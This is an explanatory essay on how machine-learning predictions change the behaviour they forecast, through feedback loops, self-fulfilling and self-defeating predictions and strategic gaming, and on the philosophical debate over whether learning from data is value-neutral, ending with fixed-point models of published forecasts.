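# How machine learning can change the behaviour it predicts, and whether learning from data is value-neutral

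## How a prediction can change what it predicts

Machine learning is a way of making predictions from records of past cases. A computer procedure called a learning algorithm searches those records for patterns and produces a model, which is a rule that turns facts about a new case into a prediction. Banks use models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate whether a patient will return within weeks, and social networks to guess which post a user will click on.

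When people act on a model's prediction, they can change the outcome it forecast. For example, a bank might set an interest rate, a hospital might arrange a follow-up visit, or a social network might put a post at the top of the screen. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this causal influence of a prediction on its own target performativity. It traces the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a sufficiently authoritative economic forecast would set off economic activity and so invalidate itself. In machine learning, the changed behaviour also usually ends up in the data used to train the next model, which creates a feedback loop.

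### Training, testing and use

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 old loans. Each record holds some facts about the borrower, such as income and existing debts (the features), and whether the borrower repaid (the outcome). The developers set 2,000 records aside and give the learning algorithm the other 8,000. The algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The developers then test the model on the 2,000 held-out records and count its mistakes. They need the held-out records because a model could score perfectly on the 8,000 just by memorising them, which wouldn't help it predict whether a new applicant will repay. Splitting the data this way is the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

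A good result on the held-out records shows that the model will do well on new applicants if they come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning that the mix of people and the link between their features and their repayments are the same. The distribution can change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a hospital's patients getting older. The model can also change it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a triage system that changes when and how patients arrive.

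Developers usually respond to both by retraining, which means fitting a new model to data gathered while the previous one was in use. But the held-out test can't reveal changes that the model itself will cause. The lender's 2,000 held-out loans all date from before the model existed, so none of those borrowers paid an interest rate that depended on its score. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the theory behind the test assumes that no model's predictions can affect the source of the data. That assumption is fair for many tasks, such as identifying birds in photographs, where the predictions have no effect on the birds.

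### The loop, step by step

A recommender system chooses or orders items for a user based on predictions of how the user will respond. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives a deliberately simple example, in which a platform may or may not promote a single video. Each user's real interest in the video is a number between 0 and 1, which the platform cannot observe. Its only data is the share of relevant recommendations the user clicked on in the past.

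The cycle begins when the model uses the user's click history to estimate the probability that they will click on a video. If the estimate is above 0.5, the video appears among the top recommendations, and otherwise it does not. Real systems are more complicated. In the notes to the code for its "For You" feed, X (2026), formerly Twitter, lists fifteen actions whose probability the model estimates for each post, including liking, replying, clicking and blocking the author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight (negative for actions such as blocking), adds up the results, makes some adjustments for variety and sorts the posts by the total.

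Whether a user clicks on a video depends on where it was ranked as well as on how much the user wanted it. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), writing about a large video platform in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, warned that a user may watch a video simply because the system ranked it high. Suppose, hypothetically, that people like two videos equally, but click on whatever is in the top slot 10% of the time and on whatever is in the fifth slot 2% of the time. After a thousand displays each, the video on top has 100 clicks and the other has 20. A model that treats clicks as a direct measure of appeal will rate the first video five times as appealing. Clicks can also depend on which other items are shown. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes a distortion that arises when a system tends to show an item beside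 popular rivals, or beside unpopular ones.

The system records the click together with the history that led to it. These records measure engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, which is only a stand-in for interest. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 randomly selected X users about their values, then compared each user's For You feed with a feed from accounts the user had chosen to follow. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to make it into the For You feed than posts that fitted them. The researchers' explanation is that people respond to things that anger them, and the platform counts the response as a wish for more. The study did not test whether the feed also changed the users.

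When a model is retrained, the new records join the old ones, the learning algorithm fits a new model, and that model determines what people see next. In the example from Pagan and colleagues, this happens after every round. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) notes that small distortions can compound as the cycle repeats. In one partial remedy, Kumthekar and colleagues added a small extra branch to their network to estimate and subtract the effect of selection, though they called the general problem open.

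The held-out test may not reveal any of this, even after the model has been in use for a while. If developers draw the new test cases from the same clicks, the test will have the same slant and the model will look accurate. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) contrasts tests on stored data, which can find an existing bias, with live or simulated tests, which can show the loop making it worse.

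### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

The promoted video is an example of a self-fulfilling prediction, which helps make itself true. The model predicts that a visitor will watch the video, so the site displays it prominently, and the visitor watches it. Traffic forecasts can instead be self-defeating (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say "self-negating"). If a navigation service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it and the route fills up.

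The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In its parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that the Last National Bank is insolvent, although the bank is sound. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the week the withdrawals have ruined the bank and made the rumour true. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict about it. In the bank's case, whoever spread the rumour can also cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right all along.

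Merton's main subject was racial prejudice. White trade unionists in America kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers were strikebreakers. Excluded workers who were short of jobs after the First World War then took work at firms whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the unionists' claim. As evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton says that Black strikebreakers almost disappeared from industries where the unions had admitted Black workers, but he gives no figures.

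Biggs (2011) gives a stricter definition in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. Someone believes a thing and acts on the belief, and the action makes the belief true; with a different belief, the outcome would have been different. At least some of the people involved also misread what happened and think the belief merely reflected the facts. Biggs uses the counterfactual to question another of Merton's examples, the claim that whites denied Black children a decent education because they believed the children were less intelligent. If the belief was mostly an excuse for hatred and fear, correcting it would not have given the children a better education, and the case would not meet the definition.

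This matters for models because a self-fulfilling prediction matches the outcome just as a correct forecast does. To tell them apart, researchers need to vary the prediction itself. Biggs describes the classic experiment, in which researchers pick pupils at random, tell teachers that these pupils have unusual potential, and compare them with the rest at the end of the year. Even this design can fail, because teachers who have heard of the experiment may not believe the list. A held-out test does not vary the predictions and only compares them with outcomes that have already happened.

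Self-defeating predictions are common but have received less attention than self-fulfilling ones. Merton called them "suicidal" prophecies and discussed them in a footnote, and Biggs leaves them out for lack of space. Fybish and Susnjak compare two hospital models. One estimates the risk that a patient will have to return soon after discharge. A high score prompts extra care, which keeps the patient at home. The other estimates the risk of death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

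Whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself depends on what people do with the score. A lender who responds to a high risk score by charging a higher interest rate makes default more likely, whereas one who used the same model but offered easier terms might make it less likely. Self-fulfilling predictions hide a model's errors, while self-defeating ones make a useful model look wrong. For example, the hospital's records show that its high-risk patients did not come back. If the hospital retrains the model on those records without accounting for who received extra care, the new model may well rate similar patients as safe, and the care may stop. However, economists proved in the 1950s that a published forecast can, under certain conditions, come true even when people react to it, as the section on mathematical models explains.

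### The routes by which a prediction acts

A prediction changes what it predicts most directly when a decision-maker or an automatic rule acts on it. The lender's interest rate and the doctor's decision to end treatment are both examples. This can happen without the scored person knowing that a score exists.

In other cases, the person being scored reacts. Someone who reads political news picked by a recommender system may come to hold different opinions. Pagan and colleagues also discuss people who leave. If a college admits few applicants from some group, others in the group may stop applying. If a voice assistant keeps misunderstanding people with foreign accents, they may stop using it. Its developers then collect speech mostly from native speakers, and the next version may work even less well for people with foreign accents.

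The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that reactions of this kind are fundamental to the sciences that study people. In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), he calls people "moving targets" because classifications interact with the people they describe and change them, and the classifications then have to change as well. He calls this the "looping effect". His main example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and therapists had come to treat eliciting more personalities as part of the therapy. The profession later renamed the disorder, and the symptoms changed again.

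In Merton's loop, the bank's depositors make a fixed description come true, whereas in Hacking's, patients change until the description no longer fits them and has to be revised. Hacking does not claim that labels always create the people they describe. On his account, it would be absurd to say that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950, but there was no recognised way to live and think of oneself as one. Hacking's loop matters to people who build models because a category such as "high-risk borrower" may not pick out the same kind of person after several years of use.

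Some people react strategically, by gaming the model. A student can pay for coaching that raises a test score without preparing them better for college. Loan applicants can open extra credit lines to look better on paper, and a patient who wants follow-up visits can exaggerate symptoms at discharge. In each case the features change, but what they are meant to indicate does not. Pagan and colleagues distinguish gaming from genuine improvement, as when a student studies harder to meet a published standard and becomes better prepared, although they admit that much of the literature does not clearly separate the two.

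The last route is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't require anyone's behaviour to change. A prediction can affect which outcomes people record. Employers learn how well people work only if they hire them, lenders learn about repayment only from people who got a loan, and police mostly record crime where they patrol. Suppose a model rates a hundred loan applicants as bad risks, though ninety would have repaid, and the lender rejects all hundred. No repayments enter the data, so the next model can't learn from it that the ratings were wrong. By Biggs's definition this is not a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the prediction distorted the records without making the applicants bad risks.

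Pagan and colleagues' simulations of their one-video platform show why it is useful to distinguish changes in people from changes in the records about them. In one version, recommendations change users' interests. Users who started above the middle of the scale end up more interested, those who started below end up less interested, and the population splits. In another version, interests stay fixed, but the platform's initial data understate one group's interest by 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. Each round of feedback adds accurate evidence about what users like, and the understatement disappears over 50,000 steps. Both results depend on assumptions the researchers built into the simulations, so they don't show which version a real platform resembles. The second result does show that feedback doesn't always make a bias worse.

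### Three claims about neutrality

People who argue over whether machine learning is neutral often run three claims together.

Data reflect values because somebody decided what to record and what should stand in for the thing of interest. Arrests are a poor measure of crime if police are much quicker to arrest some groups than others, and a model trained on arrests will learn that disparity.

Another claim concerns the learning procedure and could hold even if the data were flawless. A learning algorithm has to select some models over others on some basis. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, observes that developers typically optimise for accuracy and efficiency, not fairness. Whether favouring accuracy is a value judgement in any troubling sense is part of the debate over the value-free ideal, the view that moral, social and political values should play no part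 in drawing conclusions from evidence.

Another claim is that using a model involves value judgements. Someone has to turn a probability into a decision, and a cut-off of 0.5 treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Performativity adds to this because, if a model will change what people do, choosing the model is partly choosing what they will do.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A model that learned from biased data affects nobody if it is never used. A carefully calculated forecast of insolvency could have caused a run on Merton's bank just as quickly as the rumour did. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) makes a related distinction between "technical" bias, which it treats as a problem about knowledge, and "emergent" bias, which it treats as a product of feedback. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others,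 so later sections examine them separately. The next section covers data and the learning procedure, and the sections after it cover use.

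## Is learning from data free of value judgements?

A common view is that a learning algorithm is just mathematics, so any bias in a model must come from the data. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a well-known statement of this view on Twitter in June 2020. Users had noticed that PULSE, a tool built by researchers at Duke University to sharpen blurred pictures of faces, turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. LeCun replied that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He wrote that the tool relied on a network trained mostly on pictures of white people, and that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that biased data could not account for all the harms of machine learning. In later posts, LeCun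 listed other possible sources of bias, including a model's architecture and its training objective.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021) that data are not the only source of algorithmic bias. One of her examples is compression, in which developers delete many of the connections in a trained network so that it takes less computing power to run. Overall accuracy may hardly change, but errors rise disproportionately on kinds of cases that are rare in the training data. Those data are the same before and after compression, so they can't fully explain the extra errors, though they do help determine which groups are most affected.

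Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had given a wider account in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they sort biases by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from attitudes and institutions that existed before the system, such as unequal policing. Technical bias comes from the design and its constraints. For example, a flight-booking screen may be too small to show every flight, so the sorting rule favours whichever airlines it puts on the first page. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected. LeCun's first post was about pre-existing bias, while Hooker's compressed networks are a case of technical bias.

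But better engineering might remove technical bias. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Gabbrielle Johnson makes the stronger claim that no design could be free of values. She sets aside the problems of slanted data and of engineers under pressure to raise profits. Drawing on feminist philosophy of science, she argues that even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could not build a value-free system.

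### From data to assumptions

Johnson's first premise is that data alone never settle what to conclude from them, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. For example, the lender's 8,000 old loans might fit the rule that people with large debts default. They would then fit equally well a rule that makes an exception for people who earn more than anyone in the records. The two rules give different predictions for the next applicant who has large debts and earns that much. More records would rule out some rules, but others would always remain.

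A learner therefore needs assumptions that don't come from the data. The philosopher David Hume thought people instinctively assume the future will resemble the past. That assumption doesn't help the lender much in choosing between the two rules, because each projects a different pattern from the past. Johnson calls the more specific assumptions that narrow the choice "canons of inference". In machine learning, they include the type of model and the formula that scores its mistakes.

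A defender of the value-free ideal can agree with everything up to this point. The ideal allows moral and political values to influence which problems people study and what they do with the results. It also allows epistemic values to influence how people draw conclusions from evidence. The usual list of epistemic values comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 named accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. An engineer who chose every assumption by these standards would meet the ideal. The dispute is over whether anyone can keep these standards separate from other values.

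### Two arguments against a separate class of epistemic values

Johnson finds two arguments in the work of the philosopher Helen Longino. The "justification" argument concerns why a scientist would choose one standard over another. Kuhn's list of standards for new theories includes consistency with accepted ones. Longino proposed novelty as a rival standard because accepted theories had often ignored women. Preferring novelty is a political choice, but on her account so is preferring consistency, because it helps preserve the omissions in accepted theories. An engineer faces a similar choice between a simple model with a fixed form, such as a weighted sum, and a more flexible one that can treat different kinds of people differently. If the engineer chooses the first because it is simpler, someone can ask why simplicity should take priority in this case. Johnson expects the answer to appeal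 eventually to the system's purpose and the setting in which people will use it, which depend on social and political facts.

The "constitutive" argument, which Johnson finds more persuasive, concerns what a standard such as simplicity amounts to in a particular society. Her example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not allowed for average differences in metabolism between them. About twenty years later, research on impaired driving showed that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. Assuming one kind of patient was simpler than assuming two. Johnson argues that the assumed patient was male because the researchers' society treated men as the standard case, so the preference for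 simplicity reflected that social ranking even if nobody intended it.

The trials can also be read as failing by epistemic standards, in which case the remedy was better evidence. Women and men clear the drug at different rates, so the assumption of a single dose was false, and a researcher who cared only about the truth had a reason to check it. Johnson's argument does explain why the mistake was easy to make and lasted for two decades, but it less clearly shows that simplicity is really a social value.

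### Inductive risk

Johnson's other main argument is that any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence may be wrong, a danger philosophers call inductive risk, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. This argument doesn't depend on where epistemic values end. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, and the philosopher Heather Douglas revived and extended the argument from 2000 onwards. In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, a manufacturer should demand more certainty about buckles for seat belts than for trouser belts. Likewise, an image-recognition program that detects people with 75% accuracy would be tolerable for switching on office lights but not for steering a car around pedestrians.

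In an invented example, a hospital uses a classifier to estimate each patient's probability *p* of having a disease, and must decide whom to send for a scan. If *M* is the harm of missing a sick patient and *F* is the harm of a false alarm, the expected harm is *p* × *M* without a scan and (1 − *p*) × *F* with one. Scanning is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). This cut-off is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

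Suppose that 600 patients have a score of 0.02, 300 have a score of 0.2 and 100 have a score of 0.7, and that the scores are exactly right, so 12, 60 and 70 of them are ill. The two cut-offs then give these results:

| Cut-off | Missed cases | False alarms | Correct decisions out of 1,000 | Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 | 30 | 898 | 102 | 678 |
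| 0.1 | 12 | 270 | 718 | 282 | 378 |

The patients and their probabilities are the same in both rows. The hospital makes almost three times as many mistakes with the lower cut-off, but the lower cut-off is still the right choice if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Data about past patients cannot supply the figure of nine, because that figure compares the harm of a late diagnosis with the harm of an unnecessary scan.

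In this example, the judgement about how bad each mistake is enters after training. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that it often enters earlier, because developers can set up the training process to penalise some mistakes more heavily than others. Karaca's example is a bank that sorts applicants into low-risk and high-risk customers. A bank that is eager to lend will put the heavier penalty on turning away a good customer, and a cautious one will put it on accepting a bad customer. The two banks will get models that weigh income, savings and credit history differently, even if they train them on the same records. Karaca's credit model also returns only "accept" or "reject", without a probability that someone else could use to make the decision with a different view of how bad each mistake is.

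Treating all mistakes alike doesn't avoid the problem. If 10 people in 1,000 have cancer, a model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but finds none of the 10. Karaca therefore recommends other measures when one class is rare or some mistakes are worse than others, such as the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the sick patients and most of the patients it flags are sick.

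Karaca argues that counting how often a model's predictions match the labels in the test data is purely epistemic, but that deciding whether the match is good enough for the intended use depends on values. That seems right, since two people who disagree about how bad it is to miss a cancer will still count the same number of misses. He also classes the choice of measure as epistemic, which is harder to accept. He prefers some measures to plain accuracy because accuracy ignores how much worse some errors are than others, and he has already argued that this difference reflects social values.

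### An example from criminal justice

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Judges in parts of the United States have used it in bail and sentencing decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 COMPAS scores and found that, among people who were not rearrested within two years, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high score. Other analysts replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Researchers later proved that both findings can be true at once.

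An invented example shows why. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do. Group A has 50 people with high scores and 50 with low ones, so 40 reoffend. Of the 60 who don't, 20 had a high score, a false-alarm rate of 33%. Group B has 25 people with high scores and 75 with low ones, so 30 reoffend. Of the 70 who don't, 10 had a high score, a false-alarm rate of 14%. The model also gives low scores to half of group B's reoffenders, but to only a quarter of group A's. Except in special cases, such as when the groups reoffend at the same rate, no model can give scores the same meaning in both groups and also equalise both error rates.

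Johnson sees this dispute as a case of inductive risk. Those who want equal false-alarm rates argue that wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous does so much harm that the label should require stronger evidence. Defenders of such tools also appeal to risk, because they think judges would make more biased decisions without them. It is mathematically impossible to satisfy everyone, and we can't work out who should give way from the arithmetic alone.

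*On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) follows the development of a recidivism-prediction tool from start to finish and identifies six points at which people make trade-offs that reflect values. Developers decide what problem the tool should solve, which data to use, how to balance accuracy against making the model understandable, which definition of fairness to adopt, and what form the output will take, such as a number or a label like "high risk". Someone also decides how much to disclose about the tool when it goes into use. A court faced the question of disclosure in *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned a proprietary risk tool used in criminal sentencing.

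### Sterkenburg's reply

Tom Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) is the most detailed response to Johnson. He agrees that values enter the design of learning systems, but he thinks her argument from underdetermination reaches its conclusion too quickly. One problem is that "algorithm" can mean either the learning algorithm or the model it produces. Several of Biddle's six points are about the finished model, as is the dispute over COMPAS. Sterkenburg looks at the learning algorithm, which infers a general rule from data.

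He also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward (2021) between values as causes and values as reasons. Values are among the causes of every machine-learning project, since somebody wanted it done, and nearly every project affects things that people value. Calling a learning algorithm value-laden in that sense is therefore true but not very informative. Asking about reasons is more informative, and Ward separates motivating reasons from justifying ones. Her example is a politician who owns a nursing home and votes for more spending on care for the elderly. Profit is his motive, but the needs of elderly people may still justify the vote. Similarly, an engineer may pick a method to please an employer, and the evidence may still support that choice.

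Ward's distinction also helps interpret the best-known survey of the field's values, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). Abeba Birhane and colleagues coded 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, line by line, for the qualities the papers presented as merits. They found 59 such values, of which the most frequent were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work, and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. The survey is good evidence of the reasons influential researchers give for their work. It can't show whether those reasons were their real motives or whether there were better reasons, and highly cited papers may not resemble ordinary engineering. A defender of the value-free ideal would also welcome some of the most frequent values, such as generalisation.

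Sterkenburg's positive case divides a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning and a set of assumptions about the subject at hand. One widely used rule is to take a class of possible models and pick the one with the fewest mistakes on the training data. Its justification is a theorem. Suppose that the cases are independent draws from a single unknown source, and that the class of models is not too rich. Then for any small numbers ε and δ there is a sample size large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

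error of the chosen model ≤ error of the best model in the class + ε,

where "error" means the probability of a mistake on a new case from the same source. The result holds whatever the source is like. It also gives an epistemic reason to prefer simple classes of models, because the guarantee is stronger for them. Simplicity here is a condition for accuracy, so nobody has to prize it for its own sake.

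The theorem does not determine which class to use. Other theorems, known as "no free lunch" results, show that for every learning algorithm there are possible situations in which it will probably do badly. Ravit Dotan (2021) used them to argue that accuracy cannot settle the choice between models, and that non-epistemic values are natural candidates for settling it. Sterkenburg replies that developers can settle it using their beliefs about the subject. His example is a network for reading handwritten postcodes that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989. They designed it around facts about images, such as that a digit remains the same digit when it moves slightly, and that a detector for a stroke in one corner will be useful in the others. Even if people held those beliefs for bad reasons, the beliefs would still be about shapes rather than about what would be good for society.

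A sceptic can ask what justifies those beliefs in turn, and Hume gave reason to think that ultimately nothing does. Johnson uses this to support her case, suggesting that justification has to stop somewhere and that the decision to stop is a practical one that depends on non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg answers that the lack of an epistemic justification does not by itself mean that another kind takes its place. If Hume was right, moral and political values can't justify the assumptions either, since that would solve Hume's problem. Johnson also assumes that designers decide where to stop, but they may never have questioned whether tomorrow's images of digits will resemble today's.

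However, Sterkenburg comes much closer to Johnson when he describes how the postcode reader was built. The theorem is about the number of mistakes, but that number jumps as the network's settings change, and the usual training method needs a penalty that changes smoothly. LeCun's team therefore used the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. They also chose the network's starting values partly for convenience. Even the assumption that cases are independent draws from one source is made partly because it keeps the mathematics manageable. Knowledge of the subject did not force any of these choices. The classical theory also justifies less of current practice than it did in 1989, since modern neural networks often do well on new cases despite being far larger than they should be according to the theory.

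Sterkenburg also admits that his focus on the learning algorithm may be artificial. He treats the penalty for mistakes as part of stating the problem, which happens before learning starts. In practice, stating the problem and learning are hard to separate, as Karaca's example of the banks illustrates. He concludes that both epistemic and non-epistemic reasons shape the design of learning algorithms, and that it is a mistake to reduce one to the other. He leaves aside the argument from inductive risk, which many philosophers consider the strongest against the value-free ideal.

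### The case for keeping the ideal

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the classic answer to inductive risk in 1956, when he denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus. A doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey have different things to lose, so no single verdict on the batch's safety could suit both. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide. In the hospital example, this would mean publishing the scores of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 and leaving the cut-off to others.

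Rudner anticipated this reply. Someone who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the claim that the probability is 0.2, and that claim can also be wrong, with consequences. Jeffrey's supporters answer that having a degree of confidence isn't an act of acceptance. Critics such as Daniel Steel (2015) say that human scientists don't have ready-made probabilities and must accept data, background knowledge and a statistical model to produce any. Johnson grants that a computer may come closer than a person to Jeffrey's ideal reasoner, but she notes that most systems also classify people, and that reporting only probabilities would rule out much of what organisations use them for. Jeffrey himself was less confident than his reputation suggests, and wrote that the view faced "great difficulties".

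The makers of COMPAS describe its score as an assessment that practitioners then interpret, a division of labour that would leave the value judgements to the judge. But Johnson cites research in which risk scores sway judges' rulings and often widen disparities in sentencing. That is a good reason to hold the developers partly responsible for the effects, but a weaker reason to think that the probability itself contains a value judgement, because an accurate weather forecast also sways people.

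Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, offer another defence of the value-free ideal. They are willing to grant that science can't be free of values, and even that it would be undesirable if it were. They argue that scientists should still act as if science should be value-free, much as world peace can be worth working for even if nobody will ever achieve it. To make progress measurable, they define a "bifurcation point" as a point in the reasoning where people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. They argue that scientists should remove as many of these as they can, counting only disagreements that people actually have. The choice between measuring poverty by a fixed basket of goods and by relative income doesn't create a bifurcation point, provided that researchers say which they mean.

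If two hospitals weigh missed cases differently, their published lists of "sick" patients will conflict. Most of the conflict disappears if they publish probabilities instead, or state their cut-off and the reason for it. Menon and Stegenga give three reasons for trying to keep values out of science. First, political values have damaged science before, as when Trofim Lysenko rejected Mendelian genetics in the Soviet Union partly because he thought a rival theory fitted Soviet principles better. Second, policy in a democracy should reflect the values of citizens, not those of a few experts. Third, the public may trust science more if it seems free of values, though Menon and Stegenga acknowledge that this is an empirical claim that may not hold everywhere. Critics such as Longino reply that researchers who try to exclude values fail to notice the ones they all share, a worry that fits the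 trials of Ambien well. These critics argue that a wider range of values would expose the shared ones.

Matthew Brown reviewed the recent defences in *For Values in Science* (2024) and concluded that they generally fail. Tobias Henschen's defence, for example, treats pragmatic reasons such as convenience as distinct from values. Brown replies that pragmatic considerations are just as much of a problem for the ideal as other non-epistemic values. His reply matters for Sterkenburg's account, in which most of the non-epistemic reasons inside the learning algorithm are pragmatic, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether to count them with moral and social values. For the postcode reader, the question is almost entirely about terminology. But if a bank adopts a penalty because it is quick to compute, and a slower one would have approved different applicants, a choice made for convenience has affected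 who gets a loan.

### What remains of the neutrality claim

Bias can come from sources other than data, as Hooker's compressed networks show. The hospital's cut-off shows that even with perfect data, someone would still have to make a judgement. Johnson's argument from inductive risk applies to any system that turns uncertain evidence into a yes or a no, and to any training process that weighs some mistakes more heavily than others. Most systems that make decisions about people fit at least one of these descriptions.

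Her argument against separate epistemic values is weaker. It shows that people can disagree about simplicity or novelty for political reasons, but Sterkenburg is right that politics doesn't have to fill a gap in the evidence. Beliefs about the subject can fill it, and some of those beliefs are better supported than others. A model can come close to the value-free ideal if it only reports probabilities and its developers designed it around well-tested facts. A tool that reads postcodes will come closer than one that predicts crime from arrest records.

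Many philosophers who write about machine learning have moved on to asking which values are legitimate. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in this field. Sterkenburg's analysis doesn't support a claim that strong, but the paper's proposal doesn't depend on it. The proposal is that developers should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a stated purpose and a particular group of users. The paper rejects the view that any influence is acceptable as long as performance stays high. A medical system that is accurate in every hospital could still fail in one where doctors trust it too much. Inductive risk doesn't fully capture this kind of concern, because it is about the consequences of errors, and correct predictions can also do harm.

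## Mathematical models of predictions that alter their own targets

Morgenstern made his 1928 argument against economic forecasting when many economists hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict how the economy would move. A forecaster could try to allow for the public's reaction, but the public would react to the corrected forecast too, and it isn't obvious that the corrections would ever end.

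A generation later, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret, from public ones, which can change events. They used mathematics to study whether a public prediction of prices could still come true. In the same year, Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts, which can attract voters to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind. All three concluded that at least one possible public forecast would come true as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

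### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In an invented example, a candidate would win 59% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some supporters stay at home when victory looks certain, so the candidate loses half a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes 59%, the candidate gets 54.5%. If the pollster publishes 54.5%, the candidate gets 56.75%. But if the pollster publishes 56%, the candidate gets 56%.

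For a single number, the general proof uses the gap *R*(*ŷ*) − *ŷ*, where *ŷ* is the forecast and *R*(*ŷ*) is the outcome that follows it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At a forecast of 0 the gap is *R*(0), which can't be negative. At a forecast of 1 it is *R*(1) − 1, which can't be positive. If *R* is continuous, the gap must be zero at some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. On a graph, *R* is an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. For many quantities at once, such as the prices of different goods, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem leads to the same conclusion.

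This refutes the claim that public forecasts must defeat themselves, but it doesn't help a working forecaster much. To find 56%, the pollster needs to know how voters will react, and the proof doesn't show how to learn that. The line can also cross the diagonal several times, so that several different forecasts would each come true (see the next section). Even a correct forecast affects the vote, since publishing 56% lowers the candidate's share by three points compared with publishing nothing.

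Continuity can fail too. Votes come in whole numbers, so a real vote share moves in small steps, but this hardly matters in a large electorate. Jumps matter more when somebody acts on a cut-off. For example, if a school offers tutoring only to pupils whose predicted chance of passing is below 50%, the outcome can jump over the diagonal, where prediction and outcome are equal. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another obstacle in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

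### From one forecast to a trained model

The economists considered a central forecast of a single total, such as a price or a vote share. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and it may be too simple to predict everyone correctly even if nobody reacts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended the theory to such models in the paper that founded the field of performative prediction. They write a model's settings, such as the weights in a credit score, as θ, and define a distribution map, *D*(θ), which gives the distribution of people's features and outcomes that results from using the model with those settings. In ordinary learning theory, *D*(θ) is the same for every θ.

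"Performative Prediction" measures how strongly people react to a model with the "earth mover's distance" between two distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. The map from the model's settings to the distribution of data has sensitivity ε if changing the settings by a distance *d* never moves the distribution by more than ε*d*. In the paper's simulated credit market, ε reflects how easily applicants can game the score. An applicant who changes a feature, such as the number of open credit lines, incurs a penalty equal to the square of the change divided by 2ε. Applicants who weigh this penalty against the benefit of a lower risk score will shift each such feature by ε times its weight in the model.

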